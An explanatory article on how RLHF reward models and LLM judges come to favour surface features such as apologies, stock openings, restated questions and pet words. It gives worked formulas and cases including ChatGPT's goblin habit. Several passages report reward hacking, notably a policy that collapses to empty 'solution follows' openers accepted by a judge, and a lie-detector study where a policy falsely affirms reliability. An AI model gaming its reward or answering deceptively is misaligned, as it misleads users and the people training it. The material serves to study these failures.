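# Minor surface features exploited by optimized policies: apologies, restating the question and filler

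## Reward models, policies and minor surface features

Minor surface features are small properties of a text's wording or layout, such as a stock opening like "Great question!", an apology, a restatement of what the user asked, a closing summary, or an emoji. A writer can add or remove them without changing the substance of an answer. They matter because developers train chat assistants to score well on an automatic measure of human approval, and answers with these features sometimes score slightly higher. The assistant may then produce them far more often than anyone intended.

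The measure is usually a reward model, a second language model trained on comparisons between responses. It gives each new response a score that stands in for human approval. The model that writes the responses is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here, an action is the next piece of text. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

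### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference data, which people produce by reading a prompt and two responses and marking the better one. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, explains that this method is used because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula. The chapter also cautions that the chosen answer may not be correct, since the label shows only that the person preferred it to the other response.

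Labellers often grade how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but developers generally reduce such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. When both responses contain the same facts, labellers have little besides wording and layout on which to base their choice.

To turn these choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, writes it as the sigmoid of a difference between two scores:

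> P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A to the prompt. Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is preferred, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

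That single number reflects everything that influenced the labellers. Lambert's list of influences includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface on the screen. The formula doesn't separate legitimate influences from accidental ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. For list-style structure, the figure was 65.5%. Under the formula, a reward model with no other information would fit those rates by adding about 0.18 to a response's score for jargon and 0.64 for structure. The labels alone don't show whether the responses with jargon were also better in other ways.

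### How developers optimize against a score

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a version that used length instead of a learned score, keeping the longest of eight responses. The average response grew from 59 tokens (word fragments) to 117 on a set of conversations, and from 100 to 141 on a set of general questions. In simulated human judgements against ordinary responses, the longer ones won 52% and 48% of comparisons respectively, which is close to chance. On a third set, of technical questions, they won 57%.

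Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To keep the policy from wandering off into odd text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Training then maximizes

> average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

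The KL term is the log-probability of a response under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model, averaged over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the starting model would rarely have written. A larger coefficient β penalizes this shift more heavily.

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert gives the policy that does best under this objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. This shift applies to any feature that raises the reward, good or bad, and the formula also gives how much more common a rewarded phrase becomes. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement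 Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026. Some recent recipes for training tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it.

Optimizing hard against a proxy exposes the gap between the proxy and the real objective. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, flattened and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning.

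A newer arrangement replaces the reward model with an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. In a rubric reward the judge checks a response against a list of written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and computed

> reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

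They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding known pitfalls 0.9. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which did best overall in their tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a close variant in which undesirable properties carry negative weights.

Researchers turned to rubrics partly because preference-based reward models overfit to superficial traits, but a rubric can reward such traits too. Suppose a rubric gives 1.0 point for the right fact (essential), 0.7 for an explanation (important) and 0.3 for a closing summary (optional). A response that states only the fact earns 1.0 of the 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.50. Repeating the fact in a last sentence, which counts as a summary, raises the reward to 0.65.

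### Surface features and quirks

Take the question "How many days does February have in a leap year?" A plain answer:

> 29.

And an answer with the usual trimmings:

> Great question! You're asking how many days February has in a leap year. I apologize for any confusion around this topic. February has 29 days in a leap year. In summary, a leap-year February has 29 days.

The two answers contain the same fact. The longer one also has a stock opening, a restated question, an apology and a closing summary, none of which adds information. In an example from Lambert, by contrast, an annotator is shown the bare answer "Paris" and a version that also says how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the fuller one. Those extra words carry information, so they are part of the answer's substance, whether or not anyone needed them.

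None of the four features is bad in itself. An apology would be ordinary courtesy if the assistant had just said 28. If the user had typed "how long is Feb", restating the question would let them catch a misreading before relying on the answer. Many readers of a thirty-page report start with the summary at the end. The stock opening is the hardest to find a use for, though a nervous student might welcome one.

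Preference data can favour apologies. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool that searches labelled text for shortcuts and applies it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. In the safety portion, apologetic refusals were the strongest wording cue found. The odds of a response being chosen were 161 times as high with that language as without it. When a request is dangerous, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is often the response labellers wanted, so a reward model trained on pairs like these can be expected to score the apology highly there. This would become a problem if the model also rewarded apologies in answers to harmless questions, such as those about leap years.

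A quirk is a surface feature that raises a reward model's score although readers, or a careful judge standing in for them, do not favour it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) call such a feature a "bias" and test for it with counterfactual pairs, made by rewriting a response so that two versions differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. The feature is a bias if the reward model scores the version with it higher on average (the average gap is the feature's bias strength) while an LLM judge prefers that version less than half the time. For Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, their search found candidates that include ending a reply about Python bugs with "Hope this helps!" and putting three spaces between words.

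On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the Skywork reward model favoured only bold text out of seven formatting features. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A claim that a reward model favours a feature, or that the feature is a quirk, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts.

The results also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and expected any capable judge to work, since the faults they found are easy to see. That seems right for triple spaces but is a less safe assumption for tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges preferred the more flattering of two answers in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about half. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve kinds of bias and reports that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, remain highly susceptible to several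 of them.

Length and list formatting are larger and better-studied cases of the same problem. In one of the settings Singhal and colleagues examined, only 2% of the reward gained in training remained once they compared responses of similar length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that the length problem persists despite years of work on it. Readers sometimes prefer the shorter answer, and *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 real comparisons in which they chose it over one at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted.

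### Three claims that need separate evidence

The complaint that a chatbot apologizes too much because of its reward model packs three claims together:

1. The reward model favours the feature: other things equal, a response scores higher with it than without it.
2. The policy's feature rate, meaning the share of its responses that contain the feature, rises under optimization.
3. Readers do not want the feature.

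Scoring counterfactual pairs tests whether the reward model rewards a feature, and counting the feature in the policy's outputs before and after training tests whether the policy has come to produce it more often. Only human judgments can establish whether readers want it. Any of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

Reward models can favour features that readers also like. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of responses for each of five features, collected three judgements per pair, and compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models. The reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of the pairs testing list structure, so their preference for lists mostly matched human preference. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The samples are small, but a gap between 15% and 50% is hard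 to explain as noise.

A reward model can also favour a feature that the policy never adopts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy writes at least occasionally. In one batch of prompts asking for political opinions, Wang and colleagues found that triple spacing raised the Skywork model's score by 0.41 on average, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced version 3% of the time. They measured this by rewriting responses, without optimizing any policy. If the starting model never puts three spaces between words, no sampled response will receive that bonus.

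A feature can become more common even if the reward model doesn't favour it. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to longer responses but no extra credit for closing summaries, a policy trained on it might write more summaries anyway, because repetition is an easy way to add length. A test on pairs of responses of equal length would still show no preference for summaries.

Readers can dislike a flaw that optimization would, if anything, remove, and such a flaw is not a quirk. Repeated words, for example, lowered the Skywork model's score by 0.76 in the same search, and the judge never preferred them. Ordinary spelling mistakes also lost points with both.

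The best-documented real case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score responses higher when they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

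During training, goblin mentions rose by almost the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply, as in samples with it. OpenAI attributes this to the habit transferring from one setting to the other, and says that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples can reinforce it. A feature can therefore become more common in a setting where it was never rewarded, and auditing only that setting's rewards would not reveal the cause. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, though the company had little reason to embellish it.

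The least settled part of this case is what readers thought of the habit. OpenAI grants that a single "little goblin" could be charming and calls the habit delightful or annoying, depending on whom one asks. The complaints that Gizmodo quotes are about how often the word appeared, which was in "almost every conversation". A labeller who compares two responses to one prompt can't express that objection, because a single pair doesn't show how often the same joke recurs across conversations.

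## How a small reward turns a phrase into a habit

A labeller's slight preference for answers containing a stock phrase does little harm in any single comparison, but training can amplify it until the phrase appears in most of a chatbot's answers. The preference can grow at two points. The reward model may give the phrase more credit than the labellers did, and training the policy then multiplies the phrase's odds by a factor that rises exponentially with that credit.

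### Where the small reward comes from

In the preference data discussed above, labellers slightly favoured answers with jargon. In work presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on that data overvalue jargon, length, list structure, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user).

To make their counterfactual pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question, rewrite the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites, so side effects of the rewriting affect both versions. In the jargon condition, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

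Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher. Miscalibration is the rate at which the reward model disagrees with people, which was given earlier for lists, jargon and vagueness. It averaged 39.4% over all five features, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

Reward models favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. Reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, against 33.7% for people. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Jargon is therefore a doubtful example of a rewarded quirk, since the reward models did not usually score it higher but only penalized it far less often than people did.

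The same contrast appears in the correlations between the amount of a feature and the choice made, which averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the difference in sign matters more, because it shows that the reward model tended to favour exaggerated features that people slightly disfavoured.

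The proposed explanation is that the features accompany good answers in the training data. An expert's answer may contain technical terms and also be right. A reward model that cannot easily check whether an answer is right can learn to rely on the technical terms instead. People notice that the technical terms in the counterfactual pairs come without any extra expertise.

Another experiment supports a causal role for the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Skew fell by 26 percentage points for jargon and 30 for vagueness, with confidence intervals for both reductions well above zero. The reductions for structure and sycophancy were too small to distinguish from no change. Preference labels can therefore change a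 reward model's biases, though this doesn't prove that the imbalance in the original data caused the biases it had before.

The test texts were deliberately exaggerated, single-turn and in English, and three of the authors made the human judgments of vagueness. Nobody trained a policy against these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much a policy would have learned to use the features.

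### From a bonus to a feature rate

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, described earlier in words, gives an answer under idealized conditions:

> π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response to a given prompt, π₀ is the starting model, π\* is the best policy, and Z is the constant that rescales the probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with a few lines of calculus. At the optimum, moving a small amount of probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so r(y) − β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) must be equal for all responses. Solving for π\* gives the formula.

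Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s and language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and e^(r/β) as evidence that updates it. In this view, a bonus for a stock phrase counts as evidence just as a bonus for a correct answer does. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula also covers training on automatically checked answers, since only the source of the reward differs.

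Now suppose that a response's reward is a score for its content plus a bonus d if it contains some feature. Add up the probabilities of all responses with the feature, do the same for those without it, and divide the first sum by the second. Z cancels. If content scores are distributed alike in both groups, they cancel too, which leaves

> new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(d/β)

If a closing phrase appears in 2% of the starting model's responses, its old odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. With d = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^(d/β) = e^5, or about 148, so the new odds are about 3.03 and the new rate is about 75%.

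This change adds about 2.4 nats of KL divergence per response (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Multiplied by β, the penalty is 0.24, while the extra bonus averages 0.37. Using the phrase every time would raise the bonus to 0.49 but the penalty to 0.39, leaving a smaller surplus, so the best policy uses it in 75% of responses. In a 300-token response, 2.4 nats is only 0.008 per token, so a penalty on overall drift is a weak defence against a single phrase.

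Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward bonus of 0.5 for a feature means that labellers prefer the version with the feature in 62% of comparisons, all else equal. More generally, a bonus of d gives odds of e^d that a labeller prefers that version. The policy's multiplier is those odds raised to the power 1/β, here the tenth power. A 54.4% preference, the rate for jargon in the training data, would take a feature from 2% of responses to about 11%. A 65.5% preference, the rate for lists, would take it to about 92%.

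Only the ratio of d to β affects the multiplier, as the following values show.

| d/β | Odds multiplied by | Final rate from 0.1% | Final rate from 2% | Final rate from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 13% | 65% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% | 75% | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

These results assume that the bonus is the same whatever else the response contains. If the phrase also lowers the reward for content by 0.2, the net bonus in the example drops to 0.3 and the final rate to 29%. The results also assume that training reaches the optimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since halving every reward changes the multiplier as much as doubling β does. The value of d is specific to one reward model and may be different in another that differs only in its random seed.

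Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, so the kept response can have the feature only if at least one draft does. If 5% of drafts have it, the chance that none of 32 does is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so at most about 81% of kept responses have the feature. The rate reaches 81% only if the reward bonus for the feature outweighs every difference in content score between the drafts. If content scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the bonus is 0.5, only about 12% of kept responses have the feature.

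As with the triple spaces described earlier, neither method can reward a feature the policy never writes. Very rare features have nearly the same problem, because training uses only sampled responses. If a feature appears in one response in a million and a training run samples 100,000 responses, there is about a 90% chance that the reward model never scores an example, in which case no update makes the feature more likely. The starting rate therefore matters as much as the bonus, and anything that raises it, such as a system prompt or fine-tuning examples, makes the feature more likely to be sampled and rewarded.

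### The goblins, step by step

The goblin habit shows the process in a commercial product, with complications that the formula leaves out. OpenAI says it discovered the habit almost by accident. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI started counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "gremlin" had risen 52% and use of "goblin" had risen more, but neither increase looked alarming at the time.

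The 175% rise in "goblin" means 2.75 times as many mentions. For a rare word, odds and rates are nearly the same, and the natural logarithm of 2.75 is about 1. A bonus roughly equal to β, or 0.1 in the example above, would therefore have been enough to produce the rise. This is only a rough estimate, because the models before and after the launch differed in many other ways.

The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the creature mentions came from. Two-thirds came from the small share of responses written under the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt asked for "playful use of language", which would raise the rate of creature metaphors even before any reward applied. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that did not. It found that the reward for the Nerdy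 style tended to favour the creature words.

This comparison holds the task fixed, but other parts of the response can still vary. An answer that mentions a goblin may also have been more playful throughout, which is what the reward was supposed to encourage. OpenAI could have isolated the word's effect by replacing the goblin with a plainer image and changing nothing else, but it mentions no such test.

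The formula doesn't explain the spread beyond the Nerdy setting. It treats every prompt separately, so a reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt should have left all other responses unchanged. Instead, mentions without that prompt rose almost in step with mentions under it. This is probably because the same network weights produce all the responses, so an update that makes "goblin" more probable after one system prompt tends to make it more probable after others.

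OpenAI also describes a feedback loop involving supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in the model's outputs. Some of those outputs then become fine-tuning examples, and the model trained on them produces the tic even more often.

A model trained on a fair sample of its own outputs should repeat the tic at the existing rate. The rate rises if developers keep only high-scoring outputs, or if examples written in the Nerdy style end up teaching the model how to answer everyone. The increase can also compound over several rounds of training. Suppose the bonus equals β and 0.1% of responses contain the word. One round multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises the rate to 0.27%. If the next round measures the KL penalty from this new model,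 the odds multiply by 2.7 again. After five rounds, the rate is about 13%.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex not to mention creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

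OpenAI's account doesn't give the absolute rates. A 175% rise could take a word from one response in a million to nearly three in a million, or from one in a hundred to nearly three in a hundred. The published shares do put an upper bound on the overall goblin rate. If each mention came from a separate response, the rate under the Nerdy personality was 66.7/2.5, or about 27 times the overall rate. Since the Nerdy rate cannot exceed 100%, the overall rate was at most 3.7%, and it may have been far lower.

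OpenAI reports that creature words tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets, but doesn't say how large the bonus was. It also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins, or how many of the fine-tuning examples contained them, and it doesn't report repeating the training without the suspect reward. The diagnosis is still convincing because the mentions were concentrated in one small setting, but it remains unknown how much the reward and the fine-tuning loop each contributed.

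### Does preference training explain "delve"?

"Delve" is a more famous habit, and researchers have had to study its origin from outside the AI companies. The frequency of "delves" in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words whose use had spiked without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when writing abstracts.

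Juzek and Ward first looked for other explanations. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which counts against simple copying from training data. They also found no sign that the words were especially common in any regional variety of English, although their samples were small. A popular theory had held that labellers in countries such as Nigeria use "delve" more in their own English.

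To test preference training, they compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to each version. The two kinds of text were about equally predictable to the earlier version, but ChatGPT's text was clearly more predictable to the later one (0.886 against 1.051, where lower means more predictable). Something in the later training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but the measure covers whole texts and can't identify particular words.

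An experiment with raters in India was inconclusive. The raters showed no significant preference overall, but they preferred the version without "delve" when the other version used it in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspected that some raters already recognized the word as a mark of chatbot writing. Forcing ChatGPT to include assigned words had also made some of the texts worse.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They had the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts and found that Instruct used "underscore" 29 times as often as Base, at 124.9 uses per million words compared with 4.3. Then they generated 25,000 abstracts, discarded those containing the most notorious words, and picked 30 pairs of matched length in which one version had many Instruct-favoured words and the other had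 few. They showed these pairs to 400 raters from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire labellers.

After nearly half the raters were excluded, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with more of these words. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person supplied up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between texts, but the significance they report for it compares the preference with zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 49% to 55%, which includes an even split.

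Even taken at face value, the preference looks too small to explain a 29-fold increase in a word's frequency. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6, raised to the tenth power as in the example with β = 0.1, multiply the frequency by only 2.6. The raters were also reacting to many words at once, so each word's share of the effect is smaller still. A reward model that exaggerates the labels, a weaker penalty or repeated rounds of training could explain the difference. Juzek and Ward note that researchers have seen slight preferences produce large changes in the use of bold text and emojis. Some other part of training could also be responsible.

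The word "nuanced" fits the hypothesis poorly. Its use rose the most, by more than 8,000%, though that figure is based on only one or two uses in the Base model's text. When the word-heavy version in a pair contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time. They may have learned to distrust the word, as with "delve", but Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern after the fact and say it needs more data.

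Two later studies widen the comparison to six model families: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. Both start from 42,000 PubMed abstracts and have a base model and its instruct version each write the second half of each abstract. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, replaced hand-picked word lists with an automatic score. A word scores highly if the instruct model uses it more than both the human authors and the base model do, with a deduction for any overuse by the base model.

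Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) applied this score in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* and found a stronger shift in the instruct version in all six families. The shift was 1.73 times the base model's for Falcon and 1.19 times for Llama. Familiar words such as "furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial" ranked near the top, but so did "to", "these" and "this", so the change isn't limited to a few showy words. Both teams deleted phrases like "Certainly, here is" before counting, so the counts don't cover stock openings.

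These results show only that the change happens after the base model's training, which is less than the studies' titles suggest. An instruct model has usually gone through both instruction tuning, where it imitates example answers, and preference training. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot separate the two or establish a cause. If the example answers already overused "furthermore", the model could have learned the habit before any labeller compared two responses. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give preference training to one copy of an instruction-tuned model and not to another, then count how often each copy uses such words.

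## Stock openings, apologies and restating the question

The word counts that identified "furthermore" and "crucial" left out stock openings such as "Certainly, here is", which are very conspicuous. Training can easily reinforce these openings because they fit almost any request. Suppose that responses beginning with "Certainly" score slightly higher on average. The content words differ from prompt to prompt, but each update makes the same first word more likely, so the small gains accumulate on that word.

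Many chat models also use such openings before reinforcement learning begins, which gives training plenty of examples to reward.

### Affirmations

"Certainly", "Sure" and "Of course" usually signal that the assistant will do what the user asked. For harmless requests, labellers tend to prefer compliance over refusal, and refusals rarely begin with "Certainly". A reward model could therefore learn to treat the word as a sign of compliance and keep rewarding it even when every candidate response complies. Researchers have planted a preference for "Sure" in a reward model as a test case.

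Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, came across stock openings while studying honesty. Each of their prompts gives a model a workplace role, a set of facts that includes an awkward one, and a question that encourages it to hide that fact. Each prompt comes with a truthful and a deceptive response. A lie detector uses the model's internal activity to flag responses that look deceptive. Simulated labellers then choose an unflagged lie over the truth about 73% of the time, but a flagged lie only about 12% of the time.

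The team trained reward models on these choices, then used the reward models to train policies from two families of open models, Meta's Llama (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (0.6 to 32 billion). The labels depended only on whether a response was truthful and whether the detector had flagged it, not on how it opened. If the reward models gave higher scores to a particular opening, the most likely cause is a correlation between wording and honesty in the example responses.

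To check whether the policies had learned tricks that earn reward, Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o score batches of responses from 0 to 1 for garbled text, such as repeated tokens and odd punctuation, and for templated style, including repeated openings and closings. They averaged the two scores and also had GPT-4o summarize the patterns in the responses.

Reading responses in batches lets the judge detect repetition, but averaging makes the result harder to interpret. A policy that began every response identically but otherwise wrote clean prose could score at most 0.5. The smallest Llama policy scored 0.25 and the smallest Qwen policy 0.30, and larger Llama policies scored lower.

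The judge noted that the Llama policies opened with "Certainly" and closed with stock phrases such as "Would you like additional information?". Hollinsworth and colleagues call the problem mild. The judge's remarks don't measure how often these phrases appear, so they can't show that the habit grew. Some of it clearly came from earlier training, since in one published example the 8-billion-parameter Llama begins the body of a supply-chain report with "Certainly" both before and after reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that trained policies use the word, but it doesn't establish any of the three claims about reward, growth and readers' wishes.

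A simple count of first words would also count two different uses of "Certainly" together. In another example, a lawyer asks whether the evidence for an audit is reliable, and the smallest Llama policy answers "Certainly", although a document has gone missing. Here the word means "yes", so it is part of the answer, and it is false. An affirmation is also useful when someone asks for an action, such as cancelling an order, because it confirms that the assistant has accepted the request, but it adds very little before a finished answer.

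### Announcing a solution

Some affirmations also include a promise of reasoning, as in "Let's solve this step by step". Worked solutions often follow such sentences, so a reward model that has trouble checking the working might give a response a higher score for the promise alone.

*UNMASK* found a phrase of this type in the labels of RewardBench 2. Its method uses a language model to propose patterns in the text and write each one as a short automated test. It then checks whether responses that match a pattern are more often chosen or rejected, and keeps the patterns that also hold on data it had set aside.

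In the Math portion, responses containing "let me help you solve this step by step" were preferred 86% of the time. The phrase had an odds ratio of 22.7, which implies that responses without it were preferred about 21% of the time. The shorter phrase "step by step" had an odds ratio of only 3.75.

*UNMASK* overstates this result in describing it as Math rewarding a didactic opener over correctness. If one of the models that wrote the benchmark's responses was good at mathematics and often used this sentence, the association would appear even if the labels tracked correctness perfectly.

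These associations are in benchmark labels, and the analysis did not include a reward model. A reward model trained on labels like those in RewardBench 2 might or might not use the didactic opener. In other experiments in the same paper, the tool edited patterns out of text and checked whether an ordinary text classifier's prediction changed. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier BERT relied on three patterns that a similar classifier, RoBERTa, ignored. On two sets of film reviews, removing 13 patterns of positive and negative words hardly affected BERT's predictions, even though the patterns were strongly associated with the labels.

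In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence of a reward for empty openers in a different kind of training. They were training a policy on reasoning problems, using an LLM judge that compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. During one run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became little more than an announcement that a solution would follow, but the judge kept marking them correct.

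Zhao and colleagues then gave such openers, with no solution attached, to a range of LLM judges. The failure was widespread. Some open models accepted the openers more than half the time, while the best commercial models of the time did so only occasionally on most of the tests.

In this case, both the judge's reward for the feature and the policy's adoption of it are well documented, and an opener without an answer is obviously useless to readers. But because the opener replaced the answer, the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary opener, placed before a complete answer, also raises the reward.

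An opening announcement can help readers follow the working if it describes the method, as in "I'll find the total first and then divide by the number of days." A stock phrase like "Let's solve this step by step" could introduce any solution.

### Praise of the question

"Great question!" could earn reward because people enjoy compliments, or because friendly answers tend to be good in other ways. The effect probably depends on who rates the answer, since a user who clicks a thumbs-up button has had their own question praised, while a hired labeller may be reading a compliment to somebody else.

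The evidence on praise is so far indirect. As described earlier, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges usually preferred the more flattering of two answers, while people were evenly split. But they tested agreement with the user, and an assistant can praise a question while disagreeing with its assumptions. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't include praise in the patterns they describe, though their prompts concern data breaches and misplaced legal documents, which are unlikely to elicit it.

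Developers consider the habit of opening with praise worth preventing. Moonshot AI's grading rules for its Kimi K2 model, for example, forbid it. Such a rule shows what the company wants, but not how often the model would otherwise have praised users or how many of them would have minded.

Testing a reward model for this preference should be easy. Deleting "Great question!" from a response usually leaves the rest intact, so the original and edited versions form an unusually clean counterfactual pair.

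Praise is informative only if the assistant gives it selectively. A tutor who says "good question" once an hour tells the student something about that question. If a chatbot says it in response to nine questions out of ten, the student learns almost nothing from it, even when the question is good. Some users may still find the praise pleasant, which is a legitimate reason to prefer it.

### Apologies and regrets

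Apologies often accompany refusals, and some developers have encouraged this. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024, treated a brief apology as part of a good refusal. A policy that learned from those rules to write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" was doing what its developer intended. Whether the apology was also a quirk depends on what readers thought of it.

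RewardBench 2 contains a similar association. The odds ratio of 161 given earlier for apologetic refusals comes from the main text of *UNMASK*, but in the paper's detailed results, that number applies to a narrower pattern, a refusal phrase in answer to a prompt about personal information. Apologetic language by itself has an odds ratio of 25.5. The table shows the most relevant patterns from the Safety portion. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

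| Pattern | Odds ratio | Chosen if the pattern is present | Chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about personal information, refusal phrase in response | 161 | 100% | not calculable |
| Prompt about personal information, apologetic word in response | 15.6 | 83% | 24% |
| Apologetic language such as "sorry" | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Response starts with an apology or refusal | 15.6 | 78% | 19% |
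| Words such as "cannot" or "unable" | 10.2 | 67% | 17% |

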